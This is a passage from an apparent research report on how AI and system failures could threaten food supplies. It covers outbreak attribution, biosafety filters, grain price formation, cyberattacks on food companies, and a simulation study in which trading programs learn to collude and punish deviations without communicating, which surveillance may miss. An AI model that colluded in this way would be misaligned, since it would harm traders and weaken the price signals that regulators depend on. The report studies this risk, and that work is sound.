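Stack runs a yearly training course that ends with an exercise based on a real outbreak. Four teams receive evidence, including DNA fingerprints and aerial photographs, and decide whether the outbreak was natural, accidental or intentional. Only two of about forty teams have chosen intentional in ten years. This shows that the kind of evidence investigators would have rarely persuades people that an outbreak was intentional, though it doesn't show that the other teams were wrong.

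If deliberate outbreaks are rare, even a good test for identifying them will also produce mostly false alarms. For example, if one outbreak in 1,000 is deliberate, a test that correctly flags 90% of deliberate outbreaks and wrongly flags only 5% of natural ones will flag about 50 natural outbreaks for every deliberate one that occurs. More than 98% of its alarms will be false. A better test would help, but when attacks are this rare, even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones.

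Many outbreaks are also neither entirely natural nor deliberate attacks. Allen told Congress in February 2026 that his department had seen no sign of anyone deliberately spreading New World screwworm, a parasitic insect that had been moving north through Mexico towards the US border. But he thought cartels were probably making the natural spread worse by smuggling cattle, a crime that isn't meant to harm livestock.

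AI's effect is hard to measure because a small rise in deliberate outbreaks could go unnoticed among natural ones, whereas security agencies can at least count intrusions. The rarity of known attacks would be more reassuring if investigators could reliably recognise one.

### Safeguards built with people in mind

Older safeguards against biological weapons explicitly cover farm diseases. The United States requires import permits for plant pathogens, as the Michigan case showed. The Australia Group, a set of governments that coordinate export controls, keeps a list of controlled animal pathogens. Donachie found that 32 of these also appear on the World Organisation for Animal Health's list of notifiable diseases.

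AI safeguards are newer and less settled. Developers filter biological requests, so Hong and colleagues and SecureBio tested versions with the filters off. As with hacking, the released versions give the public less help, but such controls do not constrain open-weight models. Many developers also promise stronger protection for models that reach set thresholds of dangerous ability.

Whether a threshold covers a cattle disease depends on how its developer defines harm. A threshold based only on human deaths would not cover a disease that killed every cow in a country but no people, while one that includes economic damage might. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, developers and policymakers have not set clear and consistently applied boundaries around which abilities pose the greatest biological risk. The designers of a safeguard labelled "biological"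 may therefore not have considered farms. Filters built for human disease probably still give farms some protection, because much of the laboratory work is the same.

Outsiders can't easily check whether AI developers' biological tests cover plant and animal disease. Epoch AI found that developers often disclosed very little about the tests' methods and results, perhaps partly to avoid spreading dangerous information. That is a fair reason to withhold the questions, but a weaker reason not to say whether they cover these diseases.

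Gene synthesis companies, which make DNA to order, are another checkpoint because they can screen what a customer has ordered and who the customer is. According to *Bio x AI*, a set of proposals from the Federation of American Scientists, US screening began as voluntary guidance, and the Biden administration moved towards requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that follow a screening framework. In January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked the Biden order on AI behind that step, so the proposals are a poor guide to the current rules.

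Rules of this kind protect farms only to the extent that they cover crop and animal diseases as well as human ones. For regulators, covering them is more a matter of scope than of technology, and governments have already done so in export control lists.

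## Whether AI could be used to move food prices

A crop disease can move prices before it has destroyed much of a crop. In 2004 scientists found soybean rust in the United States for the first time. Farmers can control this fungus, but only with expensive sprays. *Identifying Supply and Demand Elasticities of Agricultural Commodities* (Roberts and Schlenker, 2010) reports that some farmers planted maize instead of soybeans because they feared the fungus. Traders expected this switch, so the price of soybeans for later delivery rose and the price of maize fell. The fear and its effect on prices faded over the next few years.

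That fungus was real. But prices had moved because of what people expected, and false information can change expectations too.

### How a staple's price forms

Farmers in any one region harvest most grains once a year, while people eat them all year, so merchants have to store them. A merchant who expects wheat to be more expensive in spring holds some back in autumn, which raises the autumn price and lowers the spring price. Storing more stops being worthwhile once the expected gain only just covers the cost of storage. Today's price therefore depends partly on beliefs about future harvests.

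People trade on those beliefs at futures exchanges, where they agree now on a price for grain to be delivered in a later month. A farmer can use a futures contract to fix a price before planting, and a miller can use one to fix the cost of flour. Speculators, who want neither grain nor flour, also trade these contracts in the hope of profit. Governments supply much of the information that traders use. The best-known source is WASDE, USDA's monthly report on world supply and demand, which forecasts harvests, exports and stocks.

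After a bad harvest, merchants with full grain stores sell from them, and buyers may hardly notice. When stores are nearly empty, the price has to rise until people eat less grain, feed less to animals or turn less into fuel. Roberts and Schlenker observe that price spikes are exceptionally steep when stocks have stayed low for several seasons.

The size of the rise depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which consumption changes when the price rises by 1%. For staples it is close to zero, because people have to eat. If it is −0.1, a 10% price rise cuts consumption by 1%. So if a harvest is 1% short and there are no stocks, the price has to rise by about 10% before consumption matches supply. If stocks cover half the gap, the rise is about 5%.

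Published estimates suggest that −0.1 may understate the effect. *Identifying Agricultural Demand and Supply Elasticities* (Berry, Roberts and Schlenker, 2012) studied maize, wheat, rice and soybeans, which together provide about 75% of the calories people consume. It used unexpectedly good and bad harvests, mostly caused by weather, which changes supply without changing how much people want to eat. It estimated a demand elasticity of about −0.05, which would turn the 10% rise into 20%. However, farmers plant more when they expect high prices. With the paper's estimate of that response (0.11) included, a lasting gap of 1% raises the price by about 6%, or 1 / (0.05 + 0.11).

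These are prices for raw commodities. Wheat accounts for little of the price of a loaf in a rich country, so the loaf's price would rise much less. Families who buy grain and cook it themselves would pay nearly the full increase.

### A false shortage and a real one

A false report of a 1% shortfall would raise the price by the same 10% if every trader believed it. If traders thought it had a one-in-five chance of being true, the rise would be about 2%. In both cases the price should fall back once somebody disproves the report, because the grain still exists. A 10% rise that lasts for one of the year's roughly 250 trading days raises the year's average price by 0.04%. A real shortfall could keep the price up until the next harvest.

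The false report still does some harm, since anyone who has to buy that day overpays and the seller keeps the difference. A one-day price rise might be enough for someone who wants to make money, but it would achieve very little for someone who wants people to go hungry.

A false belief can do more damage if people act on it in ways they can't quickly undo. A farmer who has planted maize can't switch crops in July. Governments can also cause a shortage by acting on the fear of one. In early 2008 the price of rice roughly tripled without a serious harvest failure, after India, Vietnam and other exporters restricted sales to protect their own consumers. They were reacting to real price rises in other grains. Roberts and Schlenker write that the wider price spike of 2006 to 2008 brought hunger and riots to several developing countries.

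### Food prices in 2026

War and weather moved food prices in 2026, with no known involvement of AI. The usual measure is FAO's Food Price Index, which tracks the international prices of cereals, vegetable oils, meat, dairy and sugar. The index reached 131.1 points in July, its highest reading since January 2023, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *FAO* (2026).

| 2026 | FAO Food Price Index | Change from a year earlier |
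|---|---|---|
| July | 131.1 | +1.0% |
| September | 136.0 | +5.8% |
| November | 132.0 | +5.4% |

The July figure was a three-and-a-half-year high, but it was only 1% above that of July 2025. Most of the increase came later. Even in September, the index was 15.1% below its peak of March 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine.

CSIS blames the July high on war and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, but FAO gives weather a larger role. It attributes that month's 5.8% rise in wheat prices to disrupted Black Sea exports and heatwaves, and the rise in maize prices to hot, dry weather in the United States and higher energy prices. The closure affects food prices mainly through fuel and fertiliser. Radio Farda reports that fertiliser prices rose sharply in July, after the closure had disrupted exports for months. The war therefore explains much of the increase, but not all of it.

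In early September FAO warned that a "risk premium", the extra amount buyers pay in case things get worse, was building in food (Bhowmik, 2026, *"Risk premium" building in food as prices highest since 2022*). By December the outlook for maize, and to some extent wheat, had improved. FAO forecast a global cereal harvest of 3,000 million tonnes, slightly more than the 2,974 million tonnes it expected the world to use. Even so, its chief economist, Maximo Torero Cullen, said cereal markets "remain highly vulnerable to further shocks".

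Normal price swings make deliberate manipulation hard to detect. Wheat rose by 5.8% in July and 6.3% in September for ordinary reasons, so nobody could detect an artificial rise of 1% from the monthly figures.

### Trading programs that learn to collude

Some economists worry that AI could distort markets even if nobody wants it to. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tests this in a simulated market. In the basic set-up, two trading programs know what an asset is really worth, while the other participants don't. Each program chooses how much to buy or sell in each round. A large order makes more use of what the program knows, but it also moves the price against both programs. Together they would earn the most if both held back, but each can gain by trading more while the other holds back.

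Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they couldn't send each other messages. They learned by trial and error with a simple method called Q-learning. Each program kept a running score for every order size in every situation, usually chose the order size with the best score, and sometimes tried one at random. Dou and colleagues repeated the experiment 1,000 times and ran each market until neither program had changed its strategy for a million rounds in a row.

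The programs learned to trade less aggressively. On a scale where 0 is full competition and 1 is a perfect cartel, they averaged about 0.75 in markets with little random trading by others. Their profits were about 10% higher than under competition.

The programs kept this up by punishing deviations. If the price strayed far from its level under cooperation, both traded aggressively for a round or two, which cut both their profits, and then returned to trading with restraint. When Dou and colleagues tested this explanation by hiding the previous round's price from the programs, the collusion disappeared.

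In markets with a lot of random trading, the programs made extra profits for a different reason. When an aggressive order did badly by chance, the program gave it a low score and rarely tried it again, so the score usually went uncorrected. Both programs ended up trading cautiously, which raised profits for both. Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

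The simulation suggests that collusion of this kind would make food prices less accurate rather than higher. Colluding programs trade less on their information, so prices reflect less of it. If the programs had data pointing to a poor wheat harvest, wheat would at first be slightly too cheap. People who traded against them would lose money, and governments and aid agencies that watch prices for early signs of a shortage would get a weaker warning.

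Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the Wharton paper's use of "collusion" because he takes the word to mean a secret agreement, and the paper rules out agreement, communication and intent. His objection is partly about wording, since investors lose the same money whatever the cause is called, but the wording matters in law because competition cases usually depend on whether companies agreed to something.

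A more serious doubt is whether the result would carry over to a real grain exchange. The simulated market had no harvests or storage and only two informed traders, while many well-informed firms trade Chicago wheat. Dou and colleagues' own theory predicts less collusion enforced by punishment as the number of informed traders grows. They describe the work as a proof of concept. Both programs also used the same method and settings, which Dou and colleagues say helps collusion but isn't strictly necessary.

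Learning was also very slow. The markets took between about 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle, which at one round a second is between about eight months and nearly 1,600 years. But this objection is weakening. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* describes work by Frick (2026) in which a newer learning method reached prices above the competitive level with much less training. A firm could also train its programs in a simulator before using them. Researchers are now asking the same question about programs that carry out large orders, but *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026), one such paper, also studies simulated games. Nobody has publicly shown that trading programs have learned to collude in a real food market.

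### Competitors that share pricing software

Competing retailers can have a similar problem without any learned punishment if they buy pricing software from the same supplier. The software may steer them all towards higher prices even though they never speak to each other. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the supplier as the hub. A 2021 paper by Johnson and Sokol, cited by Dou and colleagues, emphasises how common it is in online retail.

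In a study of German petrol stations, Assad and co-authors found that pricing algorithms can lead to higher prices in a real market. Petrol is much the same at every station and its price is on a sign by the road, so competitors can react to each other within minutes. A supermarket sells thousands of products and shoppers compare the whole basket, which probably makes coordination harder. However, large online grocers can read each other's prices almost as easily as petrol stations can, so the finding may still apply to them.

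A small effect of this kind could cost households more than a dramatic hoax. If shared software raised all supermarket prices in a region by 1%, a family that spends $6,000 a year on food would pay $60 more every year. The one-day false report in the earlier example would cost the same family at most $2.40, even if shops passed on the whole increase. The software's higher prices could also persist because, unlike a hoax, they involve no false claim that somebody could disprove.

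Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest found in simulations that the rules of an online marketplace can protect buyers from colluding algorithms, though the operator may have to treat sellers differently based on their past pricing.

### False news and panic buying

In May 2023 a picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, spread on social media. American share prices dipped, then recovered within minutes after officials said there had been no explosion. This brief effect fits the arithmetic for a falsehood that is easy to check. A false claim about a distant harvest might last longer, though satellite images and private crop scouts now make such claims fairly easy to check too.

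Grain prices often jump and reverse on true news as well. In the 15 minutes after USDA published its September 2025 WASDE report, maize futures fell by as much as 6 cents a bushel and soybeans by 13 cents, according to farmdoc daily (2025). Yet both ended up higher than the day before, maize by 10 cents and soybeans by 13. Traders are used to moves like this, and a false report would have to cause a larger or longer-lasting one to have much effect on what anyone eats.

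Shoppers are easier to alarm than traders. In March 2011, after the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, a rumour spread in China that iodised salt protected against radiation. Shops in many cities sold out, and some sellers raised their prices several times over. The government said there was plenty of salt, and within days people were trying to return it.

Panic buying can empty shops even when farms and factories are producing as much as usual, because shops hold so little stock. If a shop keeps a week's stock and every customer buys two weeks' worth on the same day, half the customers go home with nothing. Over the following weeks people buy less, because their cupboards are full.

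The salt rumour did not need AI, but today's models could produce more rumours, in more languages and with convincing pictures, so they would probably help someone trying to start a panic. How much they would help depends on whether panics have been limited by the number of false stories. Most rumours fail, and the ones that succeed tend to be linked to a frightening real event. There is no well-documented case of an AI-made falsehood moving the price of a staple food.

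### AI in official crop estimates

USDA already uses AI to help estimate American maize and soybean yields, according to Government Executive's *USDA is using AI, but doesn't have the required controls*. The article also reports an inspector general's finding that the department's AI systems lack some required safeguards, but it gives no example of a wrong estimate or of tampering.

A small error about yields can lead traders to a larger error about price, because prices react strongly to low stocks. In November 2025, USDA forecast a maize harvest of 16.75 billion bushels and end-of-season stocks of 2.15 billion. If the harvest forecast were 1% too high, stocks would be nearly 8% lower, a difference of about 168 million bushels.

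Some official figures also depend on the market. *The Promise of Time-Series Foundation Models for Agricultural Forecasting* (2026) explains that USDA forecasts the average price farmers will receive over a season by starting with futures prices and adjusting them for the usual gap between futures and local cash prices. If futures prices are wrong, the official forecast will be wrong too, and traders who treat it as independent confirmation of those prices will be misled. Crop estimates are less exposed because they are based on what is in the fields.

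The US government shutdown in October 2025 showed how grain markets react when official estimates are missing altogether. USDA cancelled its October crop report, as it had during the 2013 shutdown (USDA, 2026). The Dairy Site's *US farm data blackout clouds global grain trade* (2025) describes traders and farmers working without production estimates or export figures at peak harvest. Traders did not panic. Private analysts published their own estimates, and trading in grain futures was mixed, according to CME Group's *Mixed trading in grain futures amid USDA shutdown* (2025).

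USDA next lowered its maize and soybean yield estimates on 14 November. Lower yields would normally raise prices, but futures for both crops fell by at least ten cents a bushel that day, as Hoosier Ag Today's *USDA's WASDE Report Sends Grain Markets Lower Despite Yield Cuts* reports. Traders had probably expected deeper cuts. The private estimates were good enough to keep the market working for six weeks, but they left prices somewhat too high. A bad AI estimate that USDA corrected a month later would probably do about as much damage.

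### How well the safeguards work

Exchanges and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, monitor trading for signs of manipulation. This works best against people, who leave evidence such as messages, unusual orders and signs of a motive. Programs that have learned to collude by trading less than they could leave no messages, and their restraint does not look suspicious. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates shares, has warned about this kind of AI collusion. The share of manipulation that surveillance catches is unknown because the cases it misses are not counted.

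Part of the monitoring is public. The CFTC publishes a weekly report on the positions of different kinds of trader. That report also stopped during the shutdown, according to the data company Kpler (2025).

Position limits cap the number of contracts one speculator may hold, so that nobody can dominate a market. They can also apply to people who act together. In 1977 the CFTC sued members of the Hunt family of Texas because their combined soybean futures holdings were far above the limit for one trader, and the courts agreed that they had broken the rule. The limits would be harder to apply to two firms whose programs had separately learned to hold back, since nobody would have agreed to anything. Limits would also not stop thousands of small traders from moving prices because they believed a rumour.

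Daily price limits stop a futures price from moving more than a set amount in a day. They are well suited to countering a false report because they give people time to disprove it before the price has moved far. They can't prevent a large price move after a real shock. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Chicago wheat futures rose by the daily limit for several days in a row in early March 2022, and buyers who wanted protection against further rises struggled to find sellers. Economists disagree about whether such limits calm markets or only spread the same move over more days.

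The oldest safeguard covers official data. In 1905 it emerged that a USDA statistician had been leaking cotton estimates to speculators. The department now completes its major crop reports in a locked area, with no outside contact until release, so that everyone gets the figures at once. Major leaks have been rare since. This procedure guards against leaks, but it offers no protection if the figures were already wrong when they were brought into the room.

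## How far a failure spreads before people go short

A false report of a bad harvest can raise the price of wheat even though the supply has not changed. When a slaughterhouse or warehouse shuts down, some food does not arrive. Whether shoppers notice depends on how much of the supply has stopped, for how long, and how much food was already in stock.

Cyberattacks on JBS, Dole, Marks & Spencer, United Natural Foods and Fairlife are a fair test of the claim that one company's failure rarely causes a shortage, but they are weak evidence about the risk of many companies failing together. Better evidence on that risk comes from a pandemic, a solar storm and attacks on companies that supply software to shops.

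### JBS and the price of meat

JBS, the world's largest meat company, discovered ransomware on its systems on Sunday 30 May 2021. By Tuesday all its American beef plants had shut. They account for almost a quarter of the country's beef, according to a union official quoted in Farm Policy News' *JBS Systems Coming Back Online After Ransomware Attack* (2021). By Thursday JBS said every plant was working normally.

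American plants had been slaughtering about 119,500 cattle a day. They slaughtered 94,000 on the Tuesday and 105,000 on the Wednesday, then returned to about 120,000 on the Thursday (Fortozo, 2021, *Markets try to recover from slaughter reduction*). By this rough measure, the loss was about 40,000 cattle, or a third of one day's national slaughter.

JBS USA said it had lost less than a day's production and would recover it by the end of the following week. Slaughter figures suggest that it lost about a day and a half of its American beef production. The two estimates may not conflict, because the company's estimate covers its worldwide business, including chicken.

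GAO wrote in November 2026 that the attack caused a 25% spike in meat prices. Official price data don't support this.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| One distributor's price for a cut of pork shoulder, week of the attack | +25% |
| Wholesale price of Choice beef, a common supermarket grade, week of the attack | +3% |
| Retail price of beef, June 2021 | +4.5% |
| Retail price of meat, poultry, fish and eggs, June 2021 | +2.5% |
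| The same group of foods, June 2020 to June 2021 | +0.7% |

The retail figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2021). The pork figure comes from Fox Business' *Ransomware attack roiled meat giant JBS*, which reported a record price of $2.48 a pound for bone-in pork butts. This is probably where the 25% came from, though GAO gave no source for it.

A monthly average could mask a short price spike. If all meat had cost 25% more for three days out of thirty, the month's average would have risen by 2.5%, the same as the June figure. But wholesale beef rose by only about 3% that week, and shops don't usually pass on all of a brief increase. An interviewee told WGBH (2021) that retailers tend to absorb a brief shortage or spread it over time, because sudden price changes can put customers off. He expected a very different result if JBS stayed shut for a week or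 more.

Even the 2.5% overstates the effect of the attack, because prices for the same group of foods had already risen by 1.3% in May, when restaurants were reopening after the pandemic. By 29 June wholesale Choice beef had fallen to $292.34 per hundred pounds, according to Western Livestock Journal's *Market Wrap-Up* (2021), about 12% below its price before the attack.

During the closure, animals that JBS could not take went to other buyers, which pushed down the prices farmers received while meat prices rose. Dwight Mogler, an Iowa hog farmer, found other plants for his animals but estimated that the lower price cost him about $17,000 that week.

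GAO also wrote that the JBS, Dole and Fairlife shutdowns each lasted until somebody paid a ransom, which is misleading for JBS. The company paid $11 million, but it was already restoring its systems from backups and had announced that most plants would open the next day. Its chief executive said experts had warned that the attackers might have left a way back in. The backups probably did more than the payment to keep the closure short.

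### Four more outages

The fruit and vegetable company Dole suffered a ransomware attack in February 2023. A memo to shops, quoted in TechRadar's *Fruit shortages could be on the way following Dole ransomware attack*, said that the company's North American plants were "shut down for the day" and all shipments were on hold. Huff, in *Dole North America Production Grinds to a Halt After Cyberattack*, noted that it was never clear how long production stayed offline. The fruit shortages did not happen, and the visible effect was that two shops in Texas and New Mexico had no Dole salad kits for days, according to ABC17 News. Dole put its direct costs at $10.5 million and said the attack had disrupted its fresh vegetable and Chilean businesses most, according to Industrial Cyber's *Dole ransomware incident affected half of its legacy servers*.

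Marks & Spencer (M&S), a British chain that sells clothing and food, was out of action for much longer. After hackers struck in April 2025, customers could not order from its website for more than six weeks, and its shops had less choice, as Fortune (2025) reported. M&S told investors to expect a loss of about £300 million in operating profit before insurance and savings. Much of that was clothing. Food halls stayed open with gaps on the shelves, and staff who had to work by hand wasted more food. Deliveries also stalled for some of its smaller suppliers, according to Kay (2026), in *How vulnerable is Britain’s food system to cyberattack?*

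The June 2025 outage at United Natural Foods (UNFI), an American wholesaler and the main distributor for Whole Foods, came closest to a regional shortage. UNFI shut down its whole network and processed orders by hand, which interrupted deliveries to grocers across the country, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Some Whole Foods shops had bare shelves and empty freezers. CyberScoop reported that normal capacity returned within three weeks.

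UNFI expected the June cyberattack to reduce its sales by $350 million to $400 million and its net income by $50 million to $60 million, with insurance covering most of the loss (SecurityWeek's *United Natural Foods Projects Up to $400M Sales Hit From June Cyberattack*). The company's sales that quarter were $7.7 billion, so a normal week without the attack would have brought in about $620 million, and the lost sales equal about four days of trade. If those losses all fell within the three weeks of disruption, UNFI still delivered about 80% of its usual volume. American grocery prices rose by an unremarkable 0.3% in June.

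Fairlife, a Coca-Cola company that makes filtered milk and protein shakes, stopped production at its four American plants in July 2026 after ransomware reached its systems, including those used for production. Its Canadian operations continued. Most production was back 10 days after the attack (Eastlake, 2026, *Coca-Cola’s Fairlife resumes operations after attack*). Coca-Cola described supplies in shops as "largely unimpacted" (Wenk, 2026, *Coca-Cola resumes ‘majority’ of Fairlife U.S. production after cyberattack*).

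When Coca-Cola announced the restart, it confirmed that the attackers had taken data. The company gave no cost for the outage in July. Fairlife's retail sales are over $3 billion a year (ABC News' *Fairlife pauses US production after cyberattack breached milk brand's systems* (2026)), or about $8 million a day. Ten days of lost production would be worth up to about $80 million at shop prices, minus whatever was produced in Canada and whatever the plants later made up.

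Fairlife was shut for longer than JBS but disrupted the market less, partly because its milk keeps for weeks unopened. Frozen beef also keeps, but JBS supplied about a fifth of a country's beef, while Fairlife's customers could buy many other dairy brands.

### How rivals make up the loss

A simple example shows why these outages did so little harm to shoppers. Suppose a firm that makes 20% of a country's supply of some food closes for three days. The country loses 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 of a day's supply. The firm's rivals make the other 80%, so if they run 5% above normal, they add 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 of a day's supply each day and make up the loss in 0.6 / 0.04 = 15 days.

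Until then, people eat from stocks. Even with rivals supplying more, each day of the closure leaves supply 16% below normal, which adds up to about half a day's supply over three days. If shops and warehouses hold more than that, nobody has to go without.

The firm's 20% share is realistic for American meat. Four companies, JBS, Cargill, Tyson and National Beef, have 81% of the market, according to the American Action Forum, a policy institute in Washington. The 5% of spare effort is less certain. Food Engineering reported that after the attack on JBS, USDA asked the other big meat processors to take on extra work where they could. But cattle slaughter on the Tuesday after the attack fell by about 21%, close to JBS's whole share, so rivals can't have added much that day.

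Plants also added little on weekdays afterwards. The industry processed only 119,000 to 120,000 cattle a day the following week, which one analyst thought too few for a healthy market (Western Livestock Journal's *Processing utilization still badly needed*). Plants may have made up some of the loss at the weekend. The estimated total for the week of the attack leaves about 217,000 cattle for Friday and Saturday, compared with about 152,000 the week before. However, the earlier Saturday opened a holiday weekend, when plants often process fewer cattle.

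So beef had less slack than the example assumes, but the loss was still too small to matter much. A third of a day's slaughter is about 1% of a month's, and American freezers usually hold five or six days' worth of beef production.

### When many firms stop together

The arithmetic gets worse quickly if several firms fail at once, because more food is missing and fewer rivals remain to replace it.

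| Share of output that stops | Days closed | Days of national supply lost | Days for unaffected firms to make it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 0.6 | 15 |
| 40% | 3 | 1.2 | 40 |
| 60% | 3 | 1.8 | 90 |
| 60% | 14 | 8.4 | 420 |

If 60% of production stops instead of 20%, the loss triples and half as many rivals are left to make it up, so recovery takes six times as long. If the closed firms also worked overtime once they reopened, so that every firm ran 5% above normal, a three-day loss of 60% would take 36 days to make up instead of 90. After a two-week closure, though, most of the loss would probably be permanent, and people would eat something else or eat less.

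Stocks also run out sooner when a failure is larger. Suppose shops can draw on five days of stored supplies. If 20% of output is lost and competitors produce as much as they can, those supplies last about a month. If 60% is lost, they last less than nine days, and even less if shoppers panic-buy.

The closest real test came in spring 2020, when Covid-19 spread among workers at many American slaughterhouses. This was a common-mode failure, since the plants closed for the same reason at the same time. At the worst point, the country was slaughtering over a third fewer cattle than a year earlier, and some plants stayed shut for weeks. Wholesale beef prices roughly doubled. Retail beef prices rose by 10.8% in May, and some supermarkets limited how much meat each customer could buy. Farmers killed tens of thousands of hogs they could not sell.

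That was far worse than the JBS attack, but Americans did not go hungry for lack of meat, because they could buy chicken, eggs or beans. Many plants failed together, as people worried about shared systems expect, but the harm was mostly higher prices and less choice. A similar failure in a staple with fewer substitutes would be more dangerous.

### What food companies and farms share

Competing companies can share a supplier without their customers knowing. In July 2021 a ransomware gang exploited a flaw in software from Kaseya, an American company whose products let technicians manage other firms' computers. Coop, one of Sweden's largest grocery chains, had to close most of its 800 or so shops because one of its checkout suppliers used the software. The shops had food on the shelves but could not sell it. Other Swedish chains remained open.

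In November 2024 a cyberattack on Blue Yonder, which supplies software for warehouses and deliveries, disrupted two big competing British supermarket chains, Morrisons and Sainsbury's. Morrisons had to switch to a backup process for fresh food. The disruption was limited because the chains had other ways of working and did not use the product for everything.

Software that has nothing to do with food can also spread a failure. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware, which wasn't aimed at food companies, first spread through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program and reached many multinational companies. At the snack maker Mondelez it locked 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops and crashed the software that scheduled deliveries. Recovery took weeks and cost about $180 million, according to *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Food and Agriculture Sector* (Kulkarni, Wang and colleagues,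 2024). That is about 17 times Dole's direct cost.

The farm machinery market is also concentrated. By common estimates, Deere sells more than half of the large tractors and combine harvesters that American farmers buy, so a bad update or a compromised update system at that one company could affect a large share of the machines used in a harvest. It is much harder to say how many would stop, because farmers keep machines for decades, many older ones never receive remote updates, and a tractor without guidance can still plough.

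#### The solar storm of May 2024

Satellite positioning is probably the most widely shared service on large farms, and it failed during planting in 2024. On 10 and 11 May, the strongest solar storm in about two decades disturbed the upper atmosphere, which all positioning signals pass through, so buying from a different supplier would not have helped. Tractors that normally steer to within a few centimetres drifted off their lines, and some dealers told customers to stop planting until the storm had passed.

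The timing was bad, as about half of the American maize crop had been planted by 12 May. Terry Griffin, an agricultural economist at Kansas State University, estimated that farmers lost hundreds of millions of dollars. But the guidance recovered within days, and American farmers harvested a record maize yield that year.

Agronomists at Purdue University estimate that maize loses about 0.3% of its potential yield for each day planting is delayed in early May, rising to about 1% a day by the end of the month. A two-day delay therefore reduces yield by less than 1% on the affected fields. A three-week delay would reduce it by more than 10%, though few farmers would wait that long when they could steer by hand. In this case, the length of the outage mattered more than the number of farms it reached.

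#### Seasons and stocks

How long the food system can wait for a repair depends partly on the season. A flour mill that loses three days in February can catch up in March, but a farm has a few weeks to plant and perhaps less to bring in a ripe crop before rain spoils it. The FBI reported in April 2022 that ransomware gangs had hit six American grain cooperatives during the previous autumn's harvest.

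NEW Cooperative, an Iowa company that buys grain and supplies feed, was among those hit that autumn. In leaked messages, its negotiators told the gang that about 40% of American grain production ran on the company's software. The company found ways to keep taking grain and sending out feed, and there was no wider shortage. The negotiators had a reason to exaggerate the 40% figure, since they wanted the gang to fear the government's reaction. The claim shows why figures for shared software call for caution, since people outside the companies can check few of them.

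How far a failure spreads also depends on how much food is in store. World cereal stocks have recently equaled about 30% of a year's use, or more than three months' supply, although China holds a large part of them. Fresh milk and salad last only days, so a two-week failure would empty the chilled shelves in many shops long before it affected the world's supply of bread.

### If industry stopped for a year

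*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, a 2024 paper by Moersdorf and colleagues, models a much larger disaster, in which electricity and industry fail across the world for a year or more. It compares yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat in places that use a lot of fertiliser, pesticide, irrigation and machinery with yields in places that use little. It uses the pattern to estimate how yields would change if those inputs disappeared.

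If farmers rationed the fuel, fertiliser and pesticide already in store, yields would fall by an estimated 15% to 37% in the first year, depending on the crop. After the stores ran out, yields would fall by 35% to 48%. Parts of Europe, the Americas and Asia would lose up to 75%, while most African countries would lose much less because their farmers already use fewer of these inputs.

People eat only about two-fifths of the world's cereals directly. Much of the rest goes to animals or fuel, so even losses this large would not by themselves leave too little food for everyone. Governments would have to divert feed to people and keep moving it to where they live. The yield model is optimistic in that it leaves out transport, storage and cooking, all of which would be extremely difficult without electricity. But it also leaves out many ways farmers might adapt, such as planting more land, which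 makes it pessimistic.

*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, by Jehn and colleagues, uses a trade model to trace the effects of a similar loss of infrastructure across borders. In the model, most countries lost between a quarter and a half of their imports of the four crops. Such a loss would hurt a country that imports most of its wheat, even if its own fields were barely affected.

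The models estimate what a worldwide collapse would do to harvests, not how likely one is. A cyberattack is only one of the causes that Moersdorf and colleagues mention, alongside solar storms, pandemics and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere. Their scenario is also far more severe than the cyberattacks on record. In the best-known attack on a power grid, in December 2015, about 225,000 customers in Ukraine lost electricity for a few hours. A 48% fall in yields is therefore not the expected result of an attack on a farm software company.

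### Who would go short first

In a rich country the first people to go short would be those who can't easily shop elsewhere. When hackers attacked Co-op, another British grocery chain, in spring 2025, some of its shops had empty shelves. City customers could walk to a competitor, but Co-op is the main grocer on some Scottish islands, and the company gave its remotest shops priority for the stock it had. Hospital patients, care home residents and children who rely on school meals are in a similar position, because somebody else chooses their supplier.

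Food price rises would hit poor households hardest. The poorest fifth of American households spend about a third of their after-tax income on food, and the richest fifth about 8%. If food prices rose by 10% and households bought the same food, the increase would take up about 3.3% of the poorest fifth's income and 0.8% of the richest fifth's. Poor families also have less money to stock up before a shortage, and in a panic, people who can afford a month's shopping buy up food that others would have bought day by day.

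A failure does more harm in countries where many people are already short of food. The UN estimated that about 673 million people were hungry in 2024. Many of them live in places that import much of their grain and have few alternatives if a shipment doesn't arrive or prices double. An outage in a large exporting country could harm them, even without shortages in that country, if it lasted long enough to raise world prices or led the government to restrict exports.

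Smallholders would mostly escape the direct effects, since few of them have connected equipment. A family that stores its own harvest may have more months of food at home than a family in Paris or Chicago.

Higher prices would still affect families who grow most of their own food. Suppose a family grows enough for eight months and buys food for the other four at $40 a month. If a failure elsewhere raises prices by 30%, the family has to find another $48. If its cash income is $400 a year, that is 12% of it, and the family has to pay in the months before the next harvest, when it has the least money and local grain is usually most expensive.

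A failure can also spread through the fertiliser supply. Farmers in sub-Saharan Africa use much less fertiliser than the world average, which is why the yield model shows smaller losses there. Those who do buy it often depend on imports, and a delivery that comes a month after planting is of little use. A family that skips fertiliser in spring because the price has risen will harvest less in autumn, even if the company whose systems failed reopened long before.

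## Whether monitoring would notice an attack in time

How soon somebody notices an attack matters because a long failure can leave people short of food, while a short one mostly costs food companies money. Staff usually find a warm freezer by morning, but American dairy cattle carried bird flu for months before anyone identified it.

### How a detector learns what is normal

Much security software looks for known attacks, so it can miss new ones. Anomaly detection software instead records how a system normally behaves, works out the usual range and raises an alarm when something falls well outside it.

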